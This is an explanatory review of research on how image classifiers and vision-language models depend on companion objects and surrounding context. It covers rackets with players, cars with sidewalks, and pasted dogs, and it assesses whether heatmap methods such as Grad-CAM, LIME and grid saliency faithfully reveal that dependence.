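The original classifier mistook about a quarter of the streets with an airplane for runways, and none of the streets without one. It needs the airplane to recognize runways, but the airplane also often helps produce the wrong answer. Part of the difference from the racket case may come from the task. This classifier must choose between two scenes, so any evidence for "runway" is also evidence against "street", while the racket classifier can answer that there is no racket.

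### A zero gradient for a cue that matters

A ceiling on the score can make the gradient zero for a cue that matters, as in the earlier example of a sum capped at 1. A similar ceiling could hide the person on the map and still leave the racket visible. Let p be the strength of the evidence for a person and r the strength of the evidence for a racket, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that the score for "tennis racket" is

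S = min(1, 2p) × (0.4 + 0.6r)

The first factor reaches its ceiling once the person is half visible, so more evidence of a person doesn't change the score. In the original photograph, p = r = 1 and the score is 1. The derivative there is 0 with respect to p and 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 with respect to r, so a gradient map would colour the racket and leave the person blank.

Removing the objects produces a different ranking:

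| Version | p | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Racket only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Context reliance is 1 − 0 = 1, and object reliance is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the classifier reports a racket whenever the score is above 0.3, it misses the racket without the person and reports one without the racket, just like the network in the example photograph. (For this to fit the low false alarm rate on people in general, p would have to stand for something like a tennis player.)

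An occlusion map made with a small square would also leave the person blank, because covering a third of the person keeps the first factor at 1. Grad-CAM would miss the person too if the ceiling applied after the layer it uses. LIME would do better. It would give the person 0.7 and the racket 0.3 if each were a single patch and the linear model had a constant term and weighted all four versions equally.

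We don't know whether the ResNet-18 had such a ceiling. The formula shows only that a classifier can depend completely on the person even when the gradient map leaves the person blank. Plumb and colleagues make a related point about some repair methods that penalise a classifier during training for using the wrong parts of a picture. They suggest that these methods may work poorly because changing the gradient at one point need not change predictions far from that point.

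Some theoretical work supports the idea that networks learn joint evidence of this kind. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) analyses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and splits its internal description of a picture into parts for the object, the context, and the interaction between them. When an object and a scene often occur together, training strengthens the interaction. The derivation depends on CLIP's training objective, so it doesn't directly apply to a ResNet-18 trained on object labels.

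### Cats and neckties

Some of the 29 patterns are negative, meaning that one object's presence counts against the other. A cat appears in about 4% of COCO's photographs but only 1% of those with a necktie, and the network had learned to treat a cat as evidence against a tie. Hiding the cat in photographs with both often changed the network's answer about the tie, presumably from "no tie" to "tie".

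Heatmaps have trouble showing negative patterns. In a photograph of a man in a tie, the absence of a cat helps keep the score high, because adding a cat would lower it. But this absence has no location in the image, so even a perfectly accurate heatmap could not show that the network's answer depends on it.

A heatmap could in principle mark a cat in the picture as evidence against the tie, but the common methods tend to hide this. Grad-CAM and the usual LIME display leave out negative evidence, and on a gradient map a cat that lowers the tie score looks the same as a tie that raises it. Someone who saw heat on the cat might well conclude that the network mistook the cat for a tie or associated cats with ties.

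SPIRE also has trouble with negative patterns, as its authors acknowledge. It starts from photographs that contain both objects, and there are few of these when the objects seldom occur together. Based on the rounded percentages, only about 3 in 10,000 COCO photographs contain both a tie and a cat. Pasting cats into photographs of ties would provide more test pictures, but they would presumably look unnatural.

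### One map and many grey boxes

The evidence that the network relied on people is much stronger than the evidence about how often a heatmap would have hidden this. Plumb and colleagues chose one map to illustrate the problem, but didn't report how many maps for other racket photographs put heat on the person, or whether the person was hotter in the 63% of photographs where hiding people changed the answer than in the other 37%. That comparison would have been a fair test of gradient maps, because the edited pictures had already shown which answers depended on people. The example shows that a reassuring map can be wrong, but not that such maps usually are, or how Grad-CAM or LIME would have done on the same picture.

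The grey box itself might account for some of the 63%. A photograph with a large grey rectangle in it is unlike anything in COCO, and the network may fail on such pictures whatever the rectangle covers. The researchers respond that hiding objects usually makes little difference. Across all the pairs they examined, it changed the prediction 10.0% of the time on average, with a median of 7.7%. Grey boxes in general are therefore unlikely to explain a rate of 63%, but people often take up more of the picture than the objects in other pairs, and their boxes come right up to the racket. The surprising result for toothbrushes may be partly due to this, since hiding a person who is brushing their teeth leaves a toothbrush surrounded by grey.

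The unedited photographs avoid this problem but have others. So few showed a racket without a person that the researchers planned to add pictures from Google Images to give every group at least 30. If the group without people was close to that minimum, the 41.2% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, which still leaves it far below 86.6%. Rackets photographed alone may also differ from rackets in play, for example in angle or lighting.

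Comparing the two results suggests that the edits exaggerate the effect somewhat. If all the changed answers were rackets that the network found at first and then missed, hiding people would reduce recall from 86.6% to about 24%, well below the 41.2% for real photographs without people. This comparison is rough, partly because the 63% comes from training photographs and the 86.6% and 41.2% don't. But both results show a large effect, which is convincing because edited and unedited pictures have such different flaws.

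If the network's final layer had learned to depend on people, retraining that layer on pictures that break the link between rackets and people should narrow the accuracy gap on real photographs. It did. Averaged over several runs, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 81.9% on rackets with people and rose from 44.5% to 48.1% on rackets without them. Most of the gap remained, possibly because retraining only the final layer left any mixing of racket and person in the earlier layers unchanged.

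### Removal tests on newer models

Newer and larger models than ResNet-18 apparently still rely on the context as a whole. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* trained simple classifiers for COCO's 80 categories on the features of recent image models. Removing the context reduced accuracy from 91.7% to 60.5% for DINOv2-G and from 87.4% to 48.8% for SigLIP2-L.

The closest recent equivalent to removing one companion object comes from work on vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 757 COCO photographs and used an image generator to replace one object in each with something that rarely appears alongside the other objects. They might replace a skier with a bear, for example, and then ask whether the picture contains skis, which it still does. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations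 in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran the same test on newer models, whose results are in the last two rows of the table.

| Model | Finds the remaining object, original | After the swap | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.0% | 68.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 75.5% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.9% | 73.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.8% | 78.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.2% | 73.1% | 5.1 |

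These drops are far smaller than 63%, but that figure was one of the worst among some 2,700 pairs, so the median of 7.7% is a fairer comparison. Even the median is not strictly comparable, because SPIRE counts every changed answer, while a drop in accuracy reflects changes from right to wrong minus changes from wrong to right. The table therefore doesn't show that vision-language models depend less on companion objects than the ResNet-18 did. An average over many pairs could also hide a few as bad as the racket and the person.

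The swap may itself cause errors, because it adds a strange object and the generator may damage the skis while drawing the bear's feet. Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand to limit this. Another precaution is to repeat the edits with a different tool. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which removes objects to find out which ones matter most to a description of a scene, did this for 1,306 edited pictures and still found its main result, a gap between people and models.

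Other tests remove an object and ask the model whether it is still there, much like the test for false alarms on the player without a racket. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning*, a model without any repair falsely reported the missing object in 56.0% to 64.8% of cases, depending on how the researchers constructed the set. The lowest figure is for unedited pictures chosen because they contained a typical companion of the object but not the object itself, so editing can't explain it, though the choice of pictures might. In *Causal-HalBench*, three vision-language models falsely reported absent objects only 17% to 23% of the time on the photographs before any swap, even though those questions also asked about objects that often accompany something in the picture.

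In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) erased one of two objects that usually go together, such as the wheels under a skateboard, from 1,595 photographs. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% of the questions about the missing objects correctly, and Qwen3VL-32B-Instruct answered 64.5% correctly. Some of the questions are deliberately leading, such as one that asks what material the wheels are made of and offers "there are no wheels" as the last of four options. A wrong answer may therefore reflect a tendency to accept what the question assumes, as well as reliance on the skateboard.

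Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, asked larger models a more neutral question. They removed an essential part of a familiar object, such as the engines of an airplane, and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, all ten models recognised at least 93% of the parts. On the edited ones, accuracy ranged from 44.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors were hedged, since it chose "hard to see" for 39.8% of the edited pictures and "clearly visible" for only 16.1%. Telling the models that an object detector had found nothing helped some of them, but only one got above 80%.

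The test has only 118 pictures, too few to rank the models. An airplane's engines are also more closely tied to the airplane than a racket is to a person. Guo and colleagues argue that models perform better when the association is weaker, as with a bathroom without a toothbrush, because such scenes are plausible and probably appear in the training data. A tennis player without a racket is probably somewhere in between, since players do put their rackets down, but people rarely photograph them in mid-swing without one.

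## Cars, roads and sidewalks

Plumb and colleagues hid people behind grey boxes, so some of the effect may have come from the boxes themselves. Three years earlier, in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) had painted objects out of photographs so that the results still looked like photographs. They removed both the target object and the objects that appeared with it, so one can compare object reliance with context reliance in the same picture. They didn't produce heatmaps, but a heatmap meant to show context reliance should agree with measurements like theirs.

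### Removing one object at a time

Shetty and colleagues counted only the other labelled objects in a picture as context, leaving out the scene and the lighting. To remove an object, they took its outline from the photograph's labels, widened it slightly, and deleted the pixels inside. An inpainting network then filled the hole with plausible background. Inpainting works badly on large holes, so they removed only objects that cover less than 30% of the picture. The network was trained independently of the classifiers, so it could not have learned to fill holes in ways that cause them to make errors.

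The classifier was a VGG-19 network that they trained on COCO to report which of 80 kinds of object a photograph contains. Take a photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a monitor and a mouse. Removing each object in turn produces three edited copies, two of which still show the keyboard. The score for "keyboard" should be at least as high on either of those two as on the copy without the keyboard. In general, for every context object c,

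S(x without c) ≥ S(x without the target object)

A photograph violates this condition if even one context object breaks it. The violation rate for a class is

V = (number of photographs where the lowest S(x without c) is below S(x without the target object)) / (number of photographs that contain the target object)

Subtracting both sides of the condition from S(x), the score of the original photograph, shows how a violation relates to the two kinds of reliance:

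S(x) − S(x without c) > S(x) − S(x without the target object)

The left side is the context reliance for object c, and the right side is the object reliance. A violation means at least one companion object matters more to the score than the object the class is named after.

Averaged over all classes, the violation rate was 34%. Under a softer version of the condition, which compares the copy without the target object to the average of the other copies, the rate was 24%. A classifier that gave the copies random scores would violate the stricter condition in 50% of photographs with one companion object and in 80% of those with four.

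The violation rate for "mouse" was over 90%. Random scoring would produce a rate that high only if the typical photograph had at least ten companion objects. Yet the average precision for "mouse" was 0.88, one of the better results. Average precision depends only on ranking, and computer mice in COCO usually appear with keyboards and monitors, so a network can do well by recognising those objects. "Tennis racket" also combined an average precision above 0.8 with a violation rate above 50%, which supports the earlier finding about rackets with a different network and no grey boxes. Zebras, elephants and giraffes, which look like nothing else in the collection, had high precision and few violations.

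In one photograph of a desk, the score for "keyboard" was 4.67 without the keyboard and 1.99 without the monitors. The network converts each score to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−S)), which would give about 99% and 88%. It would probably still report the keyboard if the monitors were missing, but it wrongly gives "keyboard" an even higher score when the keyboard itself is missing. The violation rate counts wrong orderings like this one, whether or not they lead to a wrong answer about the original photograph.

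A mouse is also much smaller than a monitor, so painting out the monitor changes far more pixels, and some of the drop in score may come from the size of the edit. Shetty and colleagues did not control for this in the classification test, although they ran a control for segmentation.

They also trained two new classifiers with edited photographs. For the first, they added extra copies with a random object removed. For the second, they applied a penalty during training whenever a photograph violated the condition. The last column of the table gives the mean average precision on UnRel, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual situations.

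| Classifier | Violation rate | COCO | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| With random removals | 32% | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| With a penalty for violations | 25% | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Both classifiers trained on the edited images did better than the original on unusual photographs, so some of what they learned carries over to real pictures. But the classifier with the fewest violations was not the best on UnRel. A low violation rate is therefore evidence that a classifier can handle unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't measure how well.

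### When every pixel gets a label

Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel. The network divides a photograph into regions such as road, sidewalk and car, so we can see where the labels change when something is removed from it. The usual measure of accuracy is overlap, also called intersection over union. It is the area shared by the network's region and the correct region, divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect score is 1.

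Shetty and colleagues tested UperNet, a convolutional segmentation network, on ADE20K, a collection of labelled indoor and outdoor scenes. They painted out one kind of object at a time and counted how often this changed the overlap for another class by at least a threshold α:

A(i, j) = (number of photographs where removing j changes the overlap for i by at least α) / (number of photographs that contain both i and j)

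Removing cars affected the network's labelling of road in 21% of photographs and of sidewalk in 22%. The network apparently uses cars to tell the two surfaces apart. In one example, it labelled part of a road as sidewalk after the car was removed, although the picture contained no sidewalk. Removing a small street sign also changed the labels of distant parts of the road.

Not every dependence of this kind is a shortcut. Removing a plant affected recognition of its pot 50% of the time, often because the network then labelled the pot as a trash can. An empty pot looks rather like a trash can, and a person might hesitate too. Some removals helped: the network did better on chairs and sofas when armchairs, which it confuses with them, were removed. A(i, j) counts both improvements and damage, so it measures how much the answer depends on the context object but not whether that dependence is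 harmful.

To check whether the filling itself had changed the labels, the researchers made second copies of some photographs with the hole flipped left to right. The car stayed in place, and the inpainting network filled an area of the same size and shape elsewhere. The labels hardly changed. This is a better control than most, though the researchers show it for only a few examples, and the flipped hole usually won't touch the same stretch of road. Most removals also had little effect on most classes, which is further evidence that the filling wasn't responsible, since bad filling would presumably have disturbed the labels more generally.

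### Whether streets without cars are simply harder

Results on real photographs were similar. The table compares UperNet's overlap scores on 258 photographs with cars and 149 without, before and after retraining. The retraining used copies of images with one object painted out, and penalized the network if it still labelled the filled area as that object.

| Region | Network | With cars | Without cars | Gap |
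|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Original | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Road | Retrained | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Sidewalk | Original | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Sidewalk | Retrained | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

The two groups are hard to compare because they show different streets. A photograph without cars may show a country lane or a pedestrian square, where the edge between road and sidewalk is faint and any network might do worse.

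The retrained network labelled the same 149 photographs, which helps to separate the difficulty of a scene from the absence of cars. Retraining with missing objects raised the scores on car-free streets by 0.04 for road and 0.06 for sidewalk, while the scores on streets with cars stayed the same or fell slightly. It should not have helped on car-free streets in particular if difficulty explained the whole gap. Each gain is about 22% of the original gap, so reliance on context probably explains at least that much.

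It is harder to say how much of the rest is due to difficulty. After retraining, removing any one kind of object affected road in at most 9% of photographs, down from 21%, and sidewalk in at most 14%, down from 22%. Road lost more than half of its sensitivity to removals, but most of the gap remained, which suggests that car-free roads really are harder to label. However, the network was also retrained on many inpainted pictures, so some of the drop in sensitivity may be adaptation to the inpainting.

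Showing unusual scenes to people is another way to test whether they are simply harder. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with scenes from an image generator. The main object was alone in 100 scenes, and in another 100 it had companions that never appear with it in COCO. People named the main object in 98.3% of the first set and 97.3% of the second. A version of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose image model, that was trained further on COCO found it in 98.0% and 67.0%. The drop isn't explained by the number of objects, because the network's F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms, was 88.6 with four familiar companions and 48.0 with four unfamiliar ones.

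Nobody has reported the same test with people on the 149 images of car-free streets, so we still don't know how hard those are. But the result makes difficulty a less convincing explanation for such gaps in general. On real COCO photographs, Gairola and colleagues found smaller gaps between typical and atypical accompanying objects, from 5.4 to 11.0 percentage points across several kinds of current model. A larger version of one detector had a smaller gap (5.4 points instead of 9.5), while a model with far more training data than its predecessor had a slightly larger one (11.0 instead of 9.5).

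Replacing the whole background also affects recent networks. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved single objects from COCO onto other natural backgrounds. Five object detectors then missed 90% to 227% more of them than in the original photographs.

### A heatmap made for context

A removal test needs a person, or at least a list of labelled objects, to decide what to remove. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed a heatmap that searches for the relevant context by itself. It keeps the target object in view and looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that the network needs in order to label the object as confidently as before. It works as follows:

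1. Choose a region R, such as all the pixels that the network labelled "rider".
2. Replace everything outside R with a plain colour.
3. Lay a coarse grid M over the picture. A cell with the value 1 restores the original picture there, a cell with 0 leaves the plain colour, and values in between blend the two.
4. Adjust the cells by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes small steps downhill, to minimise

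λ · (sum of M) + average over the pixels in R of max(0, f(x) − f(x_M))

Here f is the network's confidence in the class at a pixel, x is the original photograph, and x_M is the partly restored copy. The first term penalizes restoring context, and the second penalizes falling short of the original confidence. A patch of context therefore stays in the map only if it recovers more confidence than λ times its area. Hoyer and colleagues use the final grid as the heatmap, which they call grid saliency.

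With an empty grid, x_M shows only the object, and the second term is the average drop in confidence when all the context is removed. This is the context reliance from the four-version comparison, except that any pixel where the confidence rises counts as zero. Grid saliency therefore includes a removal test, although the finished heatmap doesn't show its result. If the object alone is enough, the best grid is empty. Hoyer and colleagues treat a blank map as a valid result, and they obtained some for large, clearly visible pedestrians.

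### Digits on planted textures

To test grid saliency against a known answer, Hoyer and colleagues generated pictures of handwritten digits with one background texture in the top half and another in the bottom half. The network had to label the pixels of each digit. In each biased version of the training set, one digit always appeared with a particular texture, which could be in either half. Other digits sometimes appeared with that texture under the weak bias, but never under the strong bias. They repeated this for all ten digits with five textures each.

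They first confirmed that the networks had learned the bias. On pictures with random textures, the overlap for the biased digit was clearly lower than for a network without the bias, and the strong bias lowered it more than the weak one. This check uses no heatmaps, so the researchers knew independently of them that the context mattered.

They then compared grid saliency with three kinds of gradient map, all averaged down to a similar resolution: the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over copies of the picture at different brightness levels. One measure was how much heat fell on the background, which should be high only for the biased digit. The other was the share of the background heat that fell in the half with the planted texture:

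L = (heat in the half with the planted texture) / (heat in the whole background)

A map that spreads its heat at random would score about 0.5. Grid saliency scored above 0.9 under both biases, while all three gradient methods were close to 0.5. Integrated gradients put more heat on the background when there was a bias, but also put a lot there for unbiased digits. The results for the plain gradient map and SmoothGrad depended heavily on which texture the researchers used.

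These are good results for grid saliency, and they held for three backbones (the part of a segmentation network that computes its features). But the task was quite easy, because the planted cue filled half of the picture and had only two possible positions, and the digit never overlapped another object. A car on a road fills less than half the picture, and nobody knows in advance whether the network uses the car, its shadow or the lane markings beside it.

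The method also missed a side effect of the bias. When the researchers tied a texture to the digit 9, the network became worse at recognising 4, which looks similar. Presumably the texture now counted as evidence for 9 and against 4. The grid saliency maps for 4 did not show this because the method finds only context that supports the label. Grad-CAM has the same limitation.

### Riders and bicycles

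Hoyer and colleagues also applied grid saliency to a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken from a car. They added up the heat on each kind of context object. The table shows the shares of heat on bicycles and buildings when the network labelled people correctly and when it confused riders with pedestrians (the class "person").

| Correct class | Network's label | Heat on bicycles | Heat on buildings | Photographs |
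|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% | 160 |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% | 67 |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% | 217 |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% | 45 |

When the network labels someone a "rider", correctly or not, the heatmap tends to highlight bicycles. This makes sense if the network chooses that label partly based on whether a bicycle is present. Riders are usually close to bicycles, so some heat would fall on bicycles by chance. To account for this, the researchers counted the objects in a band around each rider, and the emphasis on bicycles was stronger in the heatmaps than in these counts.

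The researchers left out photographs with blank maps and those where the search failed to restore at least about 90% of the original confidence, so the percentages don't measure how often the network needs context at all. The 22% is a share of the heat in photographs where context mattered, not a rate like the 21% of photographs in which removing cars affected the road.

They also didn't remove the bicycles to see whether the network would then label the riders as pedestrians. They did run a similar test on a photograph of a cow that the network had labelled as a horse. The map highlighted the road, and when they removed all of the context, the network labelled the cow correctly. This confirms that the surroundings caused the mistake, but not that the road in particular did.

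### What a removal test would add

Grid saliency finds context that is sufficient, together with the object, to restore the network's confidence, but that context may not be necessary. If a network can recognise a rider from either the bicycle or the bicycle lane, the smallest sufficient grid restores only the smaller of the two. Removing that one from the original photograph would not change the network's confidence, because the other would still be there.

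Grid saliency also never removes the target object. In the photograph of the desk, it would keep the keyboard visible and perhaps highlight the monitors, but it could not show that the network gives an even higher score when the keyboard is missing. Finding that out requires painting out the keyboard. Grid saliency can help choose which context objects to remove, but it gives no information about object reliance.

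Hoyer and colleagues didn't draw grid saliency maps for road or sidewalk, so their results can't be compared directly with the car removals. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) later came closer to such a check in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. They point out that ordinary heatmaps for segmentation often just resemble the region that the network has marked, so they used layer-wise relevance propagation to draw a separate heatmap for each feature map in a layer. For each of these they computed the context share, the fraction of the positive heat outside the target object. They then replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measured how much each feature map's relevance changed.

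The context share correlated with this change at 0.55 to 0.80 in four networks, so features with more heat on the background tended to respond more when the background changed. This agreement is encouraging but doesn't fully validate the heatmaps, because both measures use relevance from the same propagation method. A removal test would instead measure the change in the network's output.

Dreyer and colleagues examined a photograph of a dog and a frisbee in which a detector called YOLOv6 had found the frisbee. Their heatmaps showed that features of the dog contributed to the detection, and when they painted out the dog, the detector missed the frisbee. They also switched off the dog-related feature maps for a larger set of photographs, which lowered the frisbee score by about 6% when a dog was present and made no significant difference otherwise. The missed frisbee may therefore be an unusually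 strong example, or the dog may also have affected the detector through features that the researchers left on.

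## Two classifiers trained on the same pasted images

Yang and Kim (2019) checked heatmaps more independently than Dreyer and colleagues did, in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They trained two classifiers on the same pictures, one to name an object and the other to name the scene behind it, and tested whether the two classifiers' heatmaps differed as they should.

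Their collection is called BAM, for Benchmarking Attribution Methods. To make each picture, they cut an object such as a dog or a backpack out of a COCO photograph, scaled it to between a third and half the size of a scene photograph, and pasted it at a random place in the scene. There are ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests, with 1,000 pictures of each combination. The researchers left out scene photographs that already contained any of the ten kinds of object, so the pasted object is the only one of those kinds in the picture. The download page for the software, PyPI's *BAM*, lists the same pictures twice, once with object labels and once with scene labels.

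Given a picture of a dog in a bedroom, the object classifier should output "dog" and the scene classifier "bedroom". Both receive identical pixels, so any difference between their heatmaps must come from the classifiers. A method that only traced the outlines of visible things would produce the same heatmap for both. If the object classifier depends much more on the dog than the scene classifier does, its heatmap must put more heat on the dog to be faithful.

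### What each classifier uses

This reasoning works only if the classifiers use different parts of the picture. Yang and Kim checked this by removing each part in turn. To remove an object, they used the original scene photograph, so they didn't need inpainting. To remove a scene, they filled it with grey. Both classifiers were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, and guessing would give 10% accuracy.

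| Picture | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object and scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene only | 9.7% | 95.5% |

These are three of the four versions that define object and context reliance, with accuracy used instead of the class score. Removing the object lowers the object classifier's accuracy by 81.4 percentage points but does not lower the scene classifier's. The pattern reverses when the scene is removed. Few other heatmap tests start from such a clear difference in what two classifiers rely on.

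The objects still have some effect on the scene classifier. When the researchers removed the object, the classifier's confidence rose in 86.7% of the pictures it had classified correctly, perhaps because the object had been hiding part of the scene. An earlier version of the paper, Yang's *BIM*, called an object that appears equally in all scenes "unimportant" to the scene classifier. The later version claims only that the object is less important to the scene classifier than to the object classifier, which is easier to defend.

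### Three measures

Yang and Kim rescale every heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and keep only positive values. They then compute g, the average heat over the region that the object covers. The first measure compares the two classifiers on the same pictures:

model contrast = average g for the object classifier − average g for the scene classifier

The second uses the scene classifier alone and compares each picture with a copy that lacks the object:

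input dependence = share of pictures in which g is lower with the object than without it

When the object is absent, g is the heat on the part of the scene that the object had covered. That part should be more useful for recognising the scene than a dog is, so adding the dog should lower the heat there. Both measures exclude pictures that the classifier got wrong.

The scores below are for a single picture of a dog in a bedroom and three imaginary heatmap methods.

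| Method | Heat on dog, object classifier | Heat on dog, scene classifier | Same region without dog, scene classifier | Model contrast | Passes input dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 | Yes |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 | No |

Method C behaves like an edge detector and fails both tests. Method B passes the second test just as well as method A, because input dependence counts only the direction of the change. But method B's model contrast is so small that a person comparing the two maps might not notice a difference.

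The third measure, input independence, requires a patch that looks like a dog but hardly affects the classifier. Yang and Kim start from the pixels of a dog and adjust them by gradient descent to minimise

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ − η‖δ‖ + R

Here x is a scene photograph, δ is the change that the patch makes to it, and f gives the scores for all classes. The first term penalises changes in the scores. The second rewards a large change in the photograph, since otherwise the best solution would be to leave it unchanged. R keeps the pixel values valid and the changes inside the patch. In one example the dog was plainly visible, but the vector of class scores, which had a length of 31.9, moved by only 0.2.

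A heatmap should then look much the same with and without the patch:

input independence = share of pictures in which g changes by less than 10%

If g rises from 0.40 to 0.43, the change is 7.5%, which is under the 10% limit, so the picture counts as a success. A rise to 0.52 is a 30% change and counts as a failure. Yang and Kim chose the limit by eye, because at 10% they could clearly see the difference in some of the maps.

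### Which heatmaps passed

The researchers tested Grad-CAM, the plain gradient map and several variants of the gradient map, including gradient × input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. They also measured the model contrast of TCAV, which scores a whole concept, such as "dog", instead of drawing a map.

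| Method | Model contrast | Input dependence | Input independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Highest | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Grad-CAM | Close second | In the top two | In the top two |
| SmoothGrad | Third | Behind the top two | Behind the top two |
| Gradient map | Low | In the top two | In the top two |
| Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient × input | Below SmoothGrad | Behind the top two | Behind the top two |

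Most alarmingly, the third measure showed that most methods other than Grad-CAM and the gradient map put much more heat on the region when it contained the ineffective dog, and did so in over 80% of pictures. In the published example, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation clearly highlight the dog. Yang and Kim suggest that methods that depend directly on pixel values are likely to respond to anything visible, and they question the common practice of multiplying a heatmap by the image.

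Some of these false positives may not be errors. A patch can leave the scores unchanged because it has no effect, or because it contains evidence for and against the class that cancels out. In the second case, a map that marked the favourable evidence would be correct but would still count as a false positive, because the researchers kept only positive values.

The gradient map did well on two measures and badly on the third, much like method B. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, so the heat on any region probably differs only slightly between the classifiers, even when it differs in the right direction. SmoothGrad averages away some of the noise and had a higher model contrast. The better method depends on whether the user needs few false alarms or a visible difference between classifiers.

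Grad-CAM did well on all three, but ResNet-50 suits it because the network has the design Karjauv analysed, in which the map closely follows each cell's contribution to the score. The large pasted objects also suit a coarse map, although Yang and Kim report that the model contrast scores held up when they varied the objects' size and position.

### From one scene class to ten

The object and scene classifiers are extreme cases, so Yang and Kim also tried to vary an object's importance by degrees. They made ten training sets with scene labels. In the first, dogs appeared in every bamboo forest picture and in no others. Each later set added dogs to all pictures of one more scene class, until all ten classes had them. The dog is a planted shortcut in the first set, where it identifies the class perfectly, but carries no information about the class in the last.

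For each training set, they measured how well the classifier recognised bamboo forests with and without the dog.

| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog | 97% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy without dog | 78% | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% | 81% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Drop in points | 19 | 21 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 14 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

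The drop looks more like a step than the general decrease Yang and Kim describe. It is 14 to 21 points when the dog appears in six classes or fewer, and close to zero from seven onwards. Yang and Kim compared these drops with how much more heat each method put on the dog than it did for the classifier with dogs in all ten classes. TCAV had the highest correlation with the drops, closely followed by Grad-CAM. The other methods' results changed much less, and guided backpropagation always showed the edges of the dog. Because the drops fall into two groups, a high correlation mostly shows that a method distinguishes a dog that matters from one that doesn't, and is weak evidence that the amount of heat measures the degree of reliance.

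The drops are also only a partial measure of how much the classifier relied on the dog. Even when the dog perfectly predicted the class, the classifier still recognised 78% of bamboo forests without it, so it had learned a good deal about bamboo. To test whether a dog alone is enough to produce the answer "bamboo forest", one would have to paste dogs into other scenes and count the false alarms.

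### What pasted pictures leave out

A pasted dog has a visible cut edge, and its size, lighting and position don't fit the bedroom. *BIM* acknowledges that some pictures may not look natural but argues that this doesn't affect the findings, because the pasted pixels serve only to identify a region. That is a fair defence of the comparison between classifiers, since both receive the same pictures. But an object that stands out like this is probably easier to recognise without its surroundings than a blurred racket in a player's hand.

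A bigger limitation is that object and scene are independent. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the bedroom gives the object classifier no information about whether the object is a dog. Real context does carry information, and a classifier may use it together with the object, as the racket classifier used the person. Neither classifier in BAM's main pair relies on a mixture of the two or needs both at once. However, BAM users can control how strongly each object is correlated with the scenes, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data collections. One could put most of the dogs in bedrooms, train an object classifier, and check whether its heatmaps highlight the bedroom when removal tests show that it matters.

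All three measures also concern heat on the pasted object, and Yang and Kim deliberately study false positives. The misleading map of the tennis player was a false negative, because it left out a person the prediction depended on. A method could score well on BAM even if its maps left out all the relevant context.

Model contrast also requires a second classifier. Someone who has trained only one might find an average heat of 0.4 on the racket but would not know whether a classifier that ignored rackets would have produced 0.1 or 0.4.

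Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails on BAM will probably fail harder tests too. They don't claim that success on BAM guarantees correct maps of natural photographs. The results are therefore stronger evidence against guided backpropagation than for Grad-CAM.

### Watermarks, coloured bars and a second look at TCAV

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a less artificial cue. They trained classifiers on three versions of a set of cat and dog photographs. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark near the top of the picture. In the second, half of each had it, so the watermark did not help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. They then drew heatmaps for the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, and divided the average heat in the watermark area by the average over the whole picture.

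This ratio was typically about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent, however the classifier was trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the heatmap method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%.

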